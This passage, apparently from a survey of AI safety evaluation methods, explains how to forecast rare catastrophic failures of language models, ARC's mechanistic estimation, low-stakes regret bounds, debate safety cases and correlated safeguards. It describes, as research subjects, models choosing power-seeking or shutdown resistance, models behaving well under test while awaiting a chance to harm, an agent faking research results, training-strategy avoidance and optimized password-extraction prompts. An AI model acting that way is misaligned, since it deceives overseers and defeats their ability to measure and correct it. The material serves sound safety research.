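The average error was about 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by more than 1,000-fold on average. Increasing the evaluation queries from 100 to 1,000 cut the typical error factor almost fivefold, while the log-normal forecasts barely improved.

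Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a query has more than a given chance, such as 50%, of causing the behaviour. For this they used the probability of one revealing word in the harmful answer, which is higher than the probability of the whole answer. They made forecasts only when the evaluation set would contain fewer than one such query on average. The line was typically off by a factor of about six, and the log-normal curve by a factor in the thousands. A curve that slightly underestimates the highest probabilities can greatly underestimate how often they cross a threshold.

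A third measure, aggregate risk, is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of n queries once. It can be high even if no single query is dangerous, because small chances add up over many queries. The researchers used 1,000 evaluation queries to forecast this risk for up to 500,000 queries, and their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 19.

The same method worked on behaviour that no user was trying to provoke. A Claude model wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that set an assistant up for a job such as sales or medical advice. Under each one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-choice questions in which one option meant seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The researchers forecast the probability that the model would choose that option under the worst system prompt.

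| What the researchers forecast | Typical error, line through the top ten | Typical error, log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers: worst query | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Harmful answers: frequency of dangerous queries | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Harmful answers: aggregate risk | 19-fold | 330-fold |
| Misaligned choices: worst system prompt | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Misaligned choices: frequency of dangerous prompts | 11-fold | 12,500-fold |

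The errors for the worst system prompt are small partly because a choice between two options rarely has a tiny probability. The errors were larger when no system prompt in the test had pushed the probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The line was then typically off by a factor of about 1.5 and the log-normal curve by about 1.9. When the researchers averaged the model's behaviour over sets of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's choices on such questions may differ from its behaviour on open-ended tasks.

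Angell and colleagues object that the probability of one fixed answer is a handcrafted substitute for the probability of harm. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues had sampled whole answers and counted those that contained a key word. Sometimes a query in deployment reached a 50% chance of producing such an answer when no query in the evaluation set had. In 75% of those cases, the line predicted that a deployment query would reach 50%.

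For each of 7,725 reworded requests, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer. From 30% of these estimates, they accurately predicted how likely the riskiest request in the remaining 70% was to exceed various levels of risk. This task was easier than the one Jones and colleagues attempted, because the 70% group was only 2.3 times as large as the 30% group and rewordings of the same request could fall into both.

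Jones and colleagues extended their line at most about a thousandfold. The assistant's developer would have to extend its line 10,000-fold, from 10,000 requests to 100 million. The review *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes such predictions as extremely difficult to check in practice. A full check needs as many observations as the forecast is meant to replace.

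### Where the forecasts go wrong

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) split the error of this forecast into parts with different causes.

Part of the error comes from chance, which usually makes the forecast too high. The method treats the highest of 1,000 test scores as a one-in-1,001 event, but it could be a one-in-300 or one-in-5,000 event. On the logarithmic scale that the line uses, its average rarity is about one in 1,800, so the method usually treats the top score as more common than it is. The fitted scores then appear to rise too quickly with rarity. In one case with 44 test inputs and 891 deployment inputs, the average forecast on a perfectly straight tail matched the worst score expected among about 2.7 times as many deployment inputs. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove this bias on average, but individual forecasts still vary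 by chance.

Another part comes from curvature. The forecast is too high if scores rise more slowly with rarity than the line does, and too low if they rise faster. Even the bell curve has a slightly curved tail, although it belongs to the Gumbel family.

The greatest danger is that deployment includes a rare kind of input that the test happened to miss, so the line describes only the common kinds. If the missing kind has much higher scores, the forecast is too low, and the usual bias towards overestimation may be far too small to make up for it.

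Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts of the worst case on real data were too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT, and scored each by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 test prompts to forecast that the highest probability among 2,050 others would be about 0.0005. It was actually 0.032, about 60 times higher, although the second group was only about eight times the size of the first.

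Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low. One likely reason is that they generated all their queries on a given topic from a single instruction to a Claude model, while real users' prompts are more varied. The direction of the error can also depend on how far into the tail the test reaches. Schwarzer and Niekum scored large collections of WildChat prompts on four measures, including reply length, toxicity and the chance of an offensive first word. Near the very top, high scores became rare faster than a straight line predicts, which pushes forecasts up.

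### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum address this by changing the model so that the simple forecast works. During training, a program repeatedly splits a large set of inputs into a small test group and a large deployment group. It fits the line to the test group, measures the line's error in predicting the deployment group's worst scores, and adjusts the model to reduce that error.

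Their main experiment with a language model was a password game. The system prompt contained a password and an instruction never to reveal it, and each user prompt was an attempt to extract it. The score depended on the probability that the model's first token was the password. Most prompts were moderately effective tricks, but about 0.3% ended in strings that a search program had optimized to extract the password. A test group of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment group of 891 usually contained at least one.

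Training on 33 passwords cut the squared forecast error on seven others by a factor of about 60. Training the model directly to keep passwords secret, or correcting the forecasts afterwards without changing the model, cut it by a factor of less than six. Both kinds of training made the worst leak about 40 orders of magnitude less likely.

A forecast can also become more accurate because the model gets worse. In a version that had no safeguard against this and used the same split throughout, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest leak probability on the held-out passwords rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks any direct push that would raise a prompt's risk score.

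The second experiment used a gridworld, a small simulated maze in which an agent must reach a goal. About 0.15% of the mazes were full of traps. Training for predictability reduced the squared forecast error 14-fold, and ordinary training for a higher reward reduced it by about as much. Correcting the forecasts afterwards increased the reductions to 52-fold with predictability training and 26-fold with ordinary training. The agent's worst result on new mazes also improved more with predictability training.

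On the toxic WildChat prompts, a gentler version that barely changed the model cut the squared error to about a third overall and improved the forecast in 33 of 40 held-out sets.

These gains depend on including the rare inputs in the training data. The large groups used for training contained both the optimized strings and the trap-filled mazes, and Schwarzer and Niekum tested only new sets of the kinds they had trained on. The method is therefore most useful when a developer can run a few very large tests and then needs reliable forecasts from many small ones.

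### When the unseen tail does not continue the visible one

Extrapolation makes up for the missing samples by assuming that the worst failures in use are more severe versions of the near-failures in the test. This is plausible when the assistant confuses medicines with similar names. Some pairs of names are a little more confusing than others, and a larger set of questions will include pairs that are more confusing still, so the mild cases help predict the severe ones.

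The assumption fails for the assistant that always gets a certain antivenom wrong. Only four in a million requests concern the antivenom, so a test of 10,000 will probably contain none. If the line from the worked example were extended to 100 million requests, it would forecast a failure probability of about 4% for the worst of them. But about 400 of those requests would concern the antivenom, and the assistant would fail on every one. An assistant without this flaw would get the same forecast, so the earlier argument about two models with the same test results also applies to graded scores.

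A graded score still helps if the test includes the rare kind of request. Suppose the assistant gave a wrong answer to antivenom questions once in 1,000 attempts. A pass-or-fail test would need about 750 million requests for a 95% chance of seeing one of these failures. A test that measured the probability of failure on each request would need about 750,000 for the same chance of finding the problem, because a single antivenom question would reveal it.

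Standard measures of how closely a test resembles deployment can miss this kind of gap. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be arbitrarily close by two common measures of overall difference and still have worst-case scores that are arbitrarily far apart. In their construction, deployment consists of N requests, of which two on average are of a new, high-scoring kind. As N grows, the overall difference shrinks towards zero, but the new kind still determines the worst score.

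High-scoring requests may be more common in use than in the test. A developer who can put an upper bound on this difference can adjust the forecast for it. For example, if high-scoring requests will be at most ten times as common, the developer can make the forecast for ten times as many requests. The bound has to come from knowledge of the users and the system, and the forecast still depends on the shape of the tail.

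Some failures cannot be predicted from the scores of nearby inputs. In Ladkin's example, one combination of inputs switches software into maintenance mode, and it stops doing its normal job. If the software works perfectly on every other combination, the scores stay flat right up to the trigger, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

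## Estimating failure probabilities from inside the network

If software fails only in maintenance mode, testing it on other inputs will not reveal the fault, but an engineer might find it by reading the code. A neural network's parameters likewise determine its answer to every request, including untried ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI alignment, wants to use those parameters to estimate how often a model would behave catastrophically, without first finding a request that makes it do so.

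### One network from request to verdict

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* pairs the model with a catastrophe detector, a program that reads the model's output and returns 1 if that output would cause a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. If the detector is also a neural network, the pair forms one larger network that maps each input to 1 or 0. Its average output over the input distribution is the probability of a catastrophe.

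ARC proposes to push a whole distribution through the larger network instead of running requests one at a time:

1. Describe the input distribution with a formula.
2. At each layer, use the description of the previous layer to work out approximately how the activations, the numbers that the neurons compute, are distributed.
3. At the last layer, read off the probability of a 1.

ARC is especially concerned about a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test and waits for a chance to do harm. Such a model would probably misjudge its situation occasionally. A good enough estimate of the probability of catastrophe would therefore be higher for this model than for a harmless one, even if testers never saw it misbehave.

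### Twenty conditions at once

In one of ARC's examples, the detector returns 1 only when 20 internal quantities are all too large, and each is too large in one case in 100. In a test of 10,000 requests, each condition would occur about 100 times, but all 20 would almost certainly never occur together. If the conditions are independent, we can multiply their probabilities to get (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Other relationships between the conditions give very different probabilities.

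| How the 20 conditions are related | Probability that all 20 hold |
|---|---|
| Independent | 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| Four independent groups of five, with each group's conditions always occurring together | 1 in 100 million |
| Independent, except that one request in a million sets off all 20 | 1 in 1 million |
| All 20 always occur together | 1 in 100 |

The one-in-a-million trigger would be very hard to notice. Each condition would still hold about 1% of the time, and any two would occur together only about 1% more often than independence predicts. A developer who checked the conditions in pairs would find them almost independent, yet the estimate would be too low by a factor of 10³⁴. Over 100 million requests, the assistant would cause about 100 catastrophes. To estimate the probability correctly, the method has to find the mechanism inside the network that lets one kind of request set off all 20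 conditions.

When independence does hold, knowing it greatly reduces the number of samples needed. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a detector with three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. About three million samples are enough to roughly estimate the three probabilities, and multiplying them gives 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling the combined event directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

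### A threshold six standard deviations away

A single neuron shows how the calculation works and how it can go wrong. Suppose the neuron adds three times one input to four times another, and a total above 30 counts as a failure. The inputs are independent, and each follows a standard normal, or Gaussian, distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The total is then also Gaussian. Its mean is 0, its variance is 3² + 4² = 25, and its standard deviation is 5. The threshold is six standard deviations above the mean, so

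failure probability = 1 − Φ(6) ≈ 1 in a billion

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value is at most z. The calculation uses two weights and no samples. By random testing, it would take about three billion inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing one failure.

This answer is exact only because the total is exactly Gaussian. If its standard deviation were 5.5 instead of 5, failures would be about 25 times more common. If the total kept its mean and its standard deviation of 5 but followed Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails, the failure probability would be about one in 3,500.

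The network's operations also produce distributions that are not Gaussian. Suppose the neuron applies ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero. This doesn't affect any total above 30, so the failure probability stays at one in a billion. But half of the distribution is now at exactly zero. ARC's simplest method replaces this distribution with the Gaussian that has the same mean and variance, here a mean of about 2.0 and a standard deviation of about 2.9. Under that Gaussian, the probability of a value above 30 is about 4 in 10²², which is more than two trillion times too low.

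This is the best Gaussian approximation as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, but that divergence is an average, so the far tail barely affects it. ARC points out that more elaborate descriptions of a layer have the same problem. A feature that indicates lethal outputs might be almost useless for describing typical activations, so a method that minimizes this divergence may drop it. One of the programme's main open questions is how to find a measure that gives such features enough weight.

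### A contest on small transformers

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares this kind of extrapolation with importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the rare event more likely and then reweights the results. The models were transformers with one, two and four layers that always choose the most likely next token. The rare event was the model choosing a particular target token. The inputs were strings of tokens drawn independently from one of eight distributions, such as English words, Python code and hexadecimal characters.

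The researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution to measure the true token probabilities, then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to roughly 65,000 runs, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once under ordinary sampling.

Their best extrapolation method works on the activations just before the model scores the possible next tokens. It splits each of 65,536 sampled activation vectors into two parts, one along a direction that matters for the target token and one containing everything else. It then combines every first part with every second part, treating the two parts as independent, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial vectors. The estimate is the share of these vectors that would produce the target token.

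For a true probability p and an estimate q, the researchers scored the error as

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

A perfect estimate scores 0, an estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7.

| Average error score | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian fitted to the target token's margin | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
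| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, each token changed separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk through inputs | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling had the lowest error for all three models. For the four-layer model, the error score of its better version was 44% lower than that of a constant guess, while the score for recombining activations was 18% lower. Even the best score, 1.48, is about what a method would get by overestimating every probability tenfold. Giving the recombination method many more samples helped only up to a point, and it still did worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton attribute this to the method's independence assumption.

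They still see a reason to pursue extrapolation. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code that looks random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular code, so importance sampling would estimate that code's probability as zero. Treating the code as random gives a sensible estimate of 1 in 2²⁵⁶. Extrapolation might also help with training. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate in effect trains it on failures the search has found, whereas lowering an estimate based on activations could make a failure less likely before anyone has found an example.

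### Reaching a rare event in stages

Many of the methods' raw estimates in this contest were zero, which would make the error score infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not know in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) presents a score that stays finite for an estimate of zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

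They also tested a new method on the same models and the same range of probabilities. It uses multilevel splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones:

1. Start with 2,000 activation vectors from ordinary inputs, and score each by how close the target token is to being the model's choice.
2. Keep the best 40%, and copy them until there are 2,000 again.
3. Move each copy about at random, rejecting any move that takes it below the score needed to survive the last cut.
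4. Repeat until the target token wins, then multiply together the fractions that survived each round.

A one-in-a-billion event takes about 23 rounds, because 0.4²³ is a little under one in a billion. The random moves follow an assumed distribution of activations, for which Parulekar and Liu chose Student's t with five degrees of freedom.

| Penalty | Layers | Multilevel splitting | Recombined activations | Better importance sampling method |
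|---|---|---|---|---|
| About equal for both kinds of error | 1 | 17 | 67 | 225 |
| | 2 | 51 | 54 | 443 |
| | 4 | 28 | 47 | 380 |
| Heavier for underestimates | 1 | 670 | 8 | 84,000 |
| | 2 | 20,500 | 2,020 | 285,000 |
| | 4 | 4,550 | 857 | 279,000 |

Lower scores are better, and scores are comparable only under the same penalty. Importance sampling now comes last because its estimates of zero are scored without adjustment. When the penalties for underestimates and overestimates are roughly equal, multilevel splitting has the lowest score in the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly ties with recombination in the two-layer model. When underestimates are penalized more heavily, recombination has the lowest score in all three models.

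The ranking changes because the two methods make different mistakes. Recombination usually overestimates, especially for the rarest tokens. The splitting estimates are more accurate overall but vary more, and some are far too low. The heavier penalty is nearly the same as Wu and Hilton's formula, which gives a score of about 6 to an estimate 1,000 times too high and about 992 to one 1,000 times too low, so a few bad underestimates can dominate the average. This is a reasonable way to score a method for a developer who fears catastrophe. Recombination is not reliably cautious either. Its average score for hexadecimal strings in the two-layer model was about 14,600, and overestimates alone can't produce a score above about 20, so some of its estimates must have been far too low.

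Multilevel splitting also depends heavily on the assumed tail. In a check on 12 hexadecimal target tokens, 8% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low with the t-distribution, compared with 92% with a Gaussian. The method can reach activations that no actual text would produce, and it takes 300 to 400 times as long as recombination. The true rates are uncertain, since a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs. When Parulekar and Liu left out the tokens with the fewest appearances, splitting no longer consistently performed best under equal penalties.

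### Random networks, where calculation beats sampling

In May 2026, ARC reported a case in which following distributions through a network's layers clearly beats ordinary sampling. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. The task was to estimate the average output of a network with random weights over Gaussian inputs, given those weights.

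Each neuron in such a network sums hundreds of activations with random weights. By the central limit theorem, the sum is close to Gaussian even if the individual activations are not, and it gets closer as the layers get wider. The method therefore starts with a Gaussian description, which consists of the means and covariances, the first two orders of cumulants. It then adds corrections from higher-order cumulants, which are zero for a Gaussian and describe departures such as lopsidedness. Tracking more orders takes more computation and, in wide enough networks, gives more accuracy.

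For a network of fixed depth with n neurons per layer, the researchers proved that the method can reach a given high accuracy about n times faster than sampling as n grows. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments mostly used ReLU. With 256 neurons per layer and the same amount of computation as sampling, the best versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times lower for four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

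To test the method on rare events, the researchers used it to estimate how often a final value would exceed 3. They gave it about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples. For events with a probability of about one in 570,000, its typical error was below 30%, whereas 5,695 samples would have a 99% chance of including no such event. The method still beat the alternatives down to about one in 50 million. Below that, no method did much better than guessing zero.

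The comparison covered ordinary sampling and extrapolation from samples but omitted importance sampling, which had performed best on the small transformers. "Equal computation" also means an equal number of arithmetic operations, not equal running time. The current program often takes longer to run than sampling, though ARC expects better code to fix this.

A more serious limit is that the method needs random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains that particular departures from a Gaussian can become important in a trained network, and the method would have to identify which ones to track. ARC likens the random case to the first step of a proof by induction. The next step would be to update the estimate each time training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder.

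The gap appears even in very small networks. AlgZoo, ARC's collection of models trained on simple algorithmic tasks, includes some with only a few hundred parameters for which it is still hard to match the accuracy of sampling. By comparison, the random networks with four hidden layers have about 330,000 parameters.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC nevertheless conjectures that a suitable method exists for every network. According to its matching sampling principle, each type of network has an estimator that can use a short explanation of a particular network's structure, no longer than roughly the list of its parameters. With that explanation, the estimator should meet three conditions:

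- It takes no longer than running the network on N random inputs, apart from a constant factor.
- Its average squared error is at most the variance of the network's output divided by N, which is the error of averaging N samples.
- It is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces the answer from the network's structure instead of generalizing from examples.

ARC illustrates the last condition with an estimator whose only information about a network is that its average output should be about zero. If the network returns 1 on all 100 inputs tested, a statistician would guess that it always returns 1. A mechanistic estimator would count only those 100 inputs as 1, because it has no structural evidence that the other inputs also produce 1.

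The case for the principle is that a pattern too strong to be chance must have a cause in the network. Suppose a circuit seems likely to return a 1 half the time but actually does so 49% of the time. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. A good explanation might also reveal it by showing that different parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, or that only ten of the input bits matter, so the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations.

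An explanation could yield an accurate estimate just by containing the answer, so ARC requires the estimator to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network. But "mechanistic" still has no formal definition, so the principle is more a guide for research than a claim mathematicians could prove or refute. The principle is also bold because a broad version implies, as Wu and colleagues point out, that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

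Matching the accuracy of sampling would not be enough for rare failures. If the assistant fails once in a million requests, the principle with N = 10,000 allows a squared error of about 10⁻¹⁰. An estimator that always guesses zero has a squared error of 10⁻¹², so it would easily pass. ARC hopes that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would do much better on trained ones, because they have more structure to exploit.

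Someone also has to find the explanation. A stronger version of the conjecture is that finding it takes no more computation than training the network did, because the explanation can be built up during training. If so, explaining a model would roughly double the computation needed to produce it.

### Defining the catastrophe and the requests

Even a perfect estimator would need a detector and an input distribution. ARC's default plan for the detector is a weaker but trusted AI system that has more time than the model and can question the model and run experiments. It doesn't have to catch every catastrophe. If it recognized one catastrophic answer in 1,000, the estimate would be 1,000 times too low, but a dangerous model could still stand out from a harmless one.

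The detector can miss harmful answers and raise false alarms, like the AI judges that Angell and colleagues used. The plan fails if a model can identify catastrophic answers that the detector can never recognize, or if false alarms are more common than a dangerous model's catastrophic answers. ARC thinks a useful detector is more likely to be achievable than a good estimator, but has put less work into the detector.

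A developer also has to be able to specify the input distribution explicitly. This is possible for independent tokens or Gaussian inputs, but the assistant's developer has only a sample of what people ask. The distribution must also include the dangerous requests. Choosing every token at random could produce any request, but nearly all the results would be gibberish.

ARC suggests applying an estimator to the process that a red team, a group that looks for failures, uses to produce requests. The estimator could then give the team's chance of finding a catastrophic request, even if the team never finds one. This would not help with a trigger that the team cannot produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that the model expects someone to solve after release.

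### An estimate has no guaranteed side

Interval bound propagation, a verification method that carries a range of values through a network, may produce too wide a range but never leaves out a possible output. An estimate based on approximate distributions can be too high or too low, and the calculation doesn't show by how much.

In one of ARC's examples, a network computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input, computes it again in the next layer, and returns 1 if the two answers match. They always match, but a method that describes one layer at a time doesn't retain how the first answer was computed. It therefore treats the answers as independent coin tosses and estimates a 50% chance of a match. If the network compared 20 such answers and returned 1 only when all of them matched, the method would estimate the probability of returning 1 at about one in a million, even though the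 network would always return 1.

No efficient method is likely to be accurate for every network, because the general problem is at least NP-hard. ARC imagines a set of functions, half of which never return 1 and half of which return 1 on exactly one of N possible inputs. If nobody can tell the two kinds apart in a reasonable time, 1/(2N) is a sensible estimate of the probability that any one of them returns 1. But for the functions that can return 1, the true probability is 1/N, twice the estimate. ARC argues that much rougher estimates would still be useful, because a model that deliberately causes harm should do so far more often than a harmless model does by accident.

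Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence to combine with tests on real inputs, not as certificates. The assistant's clean test shows only that its failure probability is at most 0.0003, but it does so with 95% confidence under the usual sampling assumptions. An estimate of one in a billion from the assistant's activations would have no confidence level, because nobody has measured how often these methods fail on trained models of that size.

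## When a low average is enough

Many systems don't need an estimate of their rarest failures. If errors do only minor, reversible harm, and people notice and correct them, the total harm is roughly the number of uses times the average harm per use. A bound on expected risk limits that average, whichever inputs cause the errors.

Suppose the assistant only suggests recipes, and its worst failure is a spoiled dinner that costs 20 dollars. Its clean test limits the failure probability to 0.0003, so 100 million requests would lead to at most about 30,000 spoiled dinners on average, costing 600,000 dollars. If failures are independent, their number typically varies by about √30,000, or 173, so the actual cost would almost certainly be within 2% of the average. For the catastrophic model, by contrast, the average is not a likely outcome, because the total loss over 100 million requests is either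 zero or at least a million.

### The break-even point

Whether 600,000 dollars is acceptable depends on what the assistant is worth. If each use brings a benefit b, then N uses bring a total benefit of Nb. If each use fails with probability p and each failure costs h, the expected harm is Nph. The total benefit equals the expected harm when h = b/p. The table assumes that b is one cent.

| Failure probability | Uses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one failure | Total benefit (dollars) | Break-even harm per failure (dollars) |
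|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 3 | 95% | 100 | 33 |
| 3 in 10,000 | 100 million | 30,000 | Almost certain | 1 million | 33 |
| 1 in 1 million | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 million | 100 | Almost certain | 1 million | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.001% | 100 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 100 million | 0.1 | 10% | 1 million | 10 million |

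A spoiled dinner costs less than 33 dollars, so the recipe assistant is worth releasing even if its failure probability is as high as the clean test allows. If each failure cost a million dollars, an assistant would break even only at one failure in 100 million, and showing that would take about 300 million clean tests.

The break-even harm doesn't depend on the number of uses, because benefit and expected harm grow in the same proportion, but the predictability of the outcome does. In the last row, the developer has a 90% chance of gaining a million dollars and a 10% chance of at least one loss of ten million. An insurer that covers hundreds of such products could accept that gamble, but a company that would go bankrupt after one such loss might not.

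If no benefit can make up for a single failure, the relevant figure is the chance of any failure at all, which is about Np when Np is small. To keep that chance below 1% over 100 million requests, the failure probability per request, p, must be below one in ten billion. The developer would need about 30 billion tests without a failure to show this.

### Low stakes and learning from mistakes

Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. We care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The condition also requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people, because retraining could not undo that.

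When the stakes are low, the developer doesn't have to assume that future requests will resemble the test, because the assistant can learn from the requests that actually arrive. If the mix of requests changes, the assistant does badly until it adapts, but its mistakes in the meantime do little harm.

Online learning theory measures this cost as regret, the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed model on the same sequence of requests. A short calculation shows how to limit it. Treat the model's adjustable numbers as a point w, and suppose that the loss on each request is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of w. After each request, the learner takes a small step downhill, equal to the slope times a step size η. Let u be the best fixed model, at a distance of at most D from the starting point, and let G be the steepest slope. Each step then changes the squared distance between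 w and u by at most

−2η × (loss at w − loss at u) + η²G²

When the learner does much worse than u on a request, the first term dominates and the step brings it closer to u. The squared distance starts at no more than D² and can't fall below zero, so the learner can't keep doing much worse. Adding up the changes over T requests gives

regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

and the best choice of η makes the right side DG√T. Nothing in the calculation requires the requests to be independent or to come from a fixed distribution.

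On one request, the starting model can be at most DG worse than u. Christiano's version instead uses ρ, the largest difference that a single decision can make. It also allows for a delay of k decisions before the system can learn from a given one. The goal is a total loss within about ρk√T of what a well-aligned system would incur.

For the recipe assistant, ρ is 20 dollars and T is 100 million. If it learns from each request before the next one arrives, and we take the constant in the formula as 1, its regret is at most 200,000 dollars, or a fifth of a cent per request. With a delay of 100 requests, the bound rises to 20 million dollars. With a delay of 10,000 requests, it reaches two billion dollars, the cost of spoiling every dinner, so it no longer guarantees anything.

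Now suppose one decision could cost a million dollars. Even with no delay, the formula allows a regret of ten billion dollars, as much as 10,000 worst-case errors. The average regret per request still shrinks as T grows, but later improvement can't undo a death caused by an early mistake.

The proof requires convex losses, which neural networks don't have. Christiano expects a similar bound to hold for them anyway, because he thinks the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find, but he doesn't prove this.

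The learner also has to find out the true loss from each decision. Christiano assumes a perfect measure of loss to separate the problem of finding one from the problem of rare catastrophes. Without such a measure, small errors can add up unnoticed. He warns that even in a world where every big change takes thousands of small steps, things could go badly wrong if people can't understand what the steps are doing.

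### A safety case built on debate

Researchers have proposed debate between AI systems as a way to measure the loss when people can't judge an answer directly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sketches a safety case built on this idea. A safety case is a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that a particular use of a system is acceptably safe.

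Their example is an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, returns a research paper, and then the company resets the data centre. During training, one copy of the model breaks its answer into smaller claims, and another copy estimates how likely each claim is to be true. A simulated human judge settles the remaining dispute, and the training program rewards the two copies accordingly. The researchers want a game in which honesty is the best strategy. Their argument has four main claims:

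1. Training has taught the agent to play the game almost as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases, ε′.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate from rising above a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first three claims bound an average, and the fourth uses the low-stakes condition to infer safety from that bound. Buhl and colleagues also state the result as regret of order ρk√T + ρε′T. The second term covers errors that debate never corrects, so it grows in proportion to the number of decisions, T. With ε′ at one in 1,000, it allows the equivalent of 100,000 worst-case errors in 100 million decisions.

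To support the fourth claim, the researchers would estimate how many bad actions successful sabotage takes, then calculate how likely the agent is to take that many in one run. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, each with a one in 1,000 chance of being bad, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in nine million.

But an error rate doesn't show that errors are independent. An agent that behaves perfectly in nine runs out of ten and takes ten bad actions in the tenth has the same error rate, and it succeeds 10% of the time. By Markov's inequality, no agent with that error rate can succeed more often. Buhl and colleagues accept that the remaining errors could form a coordinated plan, so the average alone only limits the chance of success to 10%. To lower that limit to one in a million, the developer would need an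 error rate of one in 100 million or evidence that errors don't cluster.

If one bad action is enough for a catastrophe, the fourth claim fails by definition. Buhl and colleagues say the third also fails, because the harm may come before the next round of training, and an agent could behave well until it has a single decisive opportunity. They suggest, among other things, holding the debate over several candidate actions before the agent carries out any of them. This would reduce errors, but they acknowledge it would not fully repair the fourth claim.

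Even for low-stakes uses, they don't consider the argument strong with current techniques. One major gap is that nobody knows how to guarantee that a model hasn't avoided certain winning strategies to keep training from reinforcing them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more broadly that alignment safety cases tend to justify a system at release, whereas established safety engineering manages hazards throughout a system's life.

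The distinction between recoverable and unrecoverable harm also appears in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats from the company's internal use of its models.

### Three safeguards in a row

A developer facing high stakes might reply that no single component has to be nearly perfect. Suppose the medical assistant has three safeguards: an automatic filter, a second model that checks each answer, and a pharmacist who reviews it. If each misses one dangerous answer in 1,000, multiplying the three probabilities suggests that only one dangerous answer in a billion gets past all three.

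That calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently. The second must miss only one in 1,000 of the answers that the first missed, and the third must do equally well on the answers that the first two missed. If all three miss the same answers, one in 1,000 gets through.

Safeguards can fail together even if they share no components, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose 1% of dangerous answers are subtle, and each of three safeguards independently misses a tenth of these and catches all the others. Each safeguard then misses one dangerous answer in 1,000 overall. One subtle answer in 1,000 gets past all three, which is one in 100,000 of all dangerous answers. Multiplying the three overall miss rates would give one in a billion, which is 10,000 times too low.

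The same reasoning gives a general formula. If θ is the chance that a safeguard misses a particular case, then two similar safeguards that work separately both miss a randomly chosen case with probability

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Multiplication is correct only if the variance is zero, meaning that every case is equally hard.

Testing each safeguard separately doesn't reveal whether they tend to miss the same answers. In a test with 10,000 dangerous answers, each safeguard would miss about ten either way. To show with 95% confidence that the second safeguard misses at most one in 1,000 of what the first misses, the developer would need about 3,000 answers the first had missed, and finding them would take about three million dangerous answers. The same check on the third safeguard would take about three billion, as many as a direct test of the whole system.

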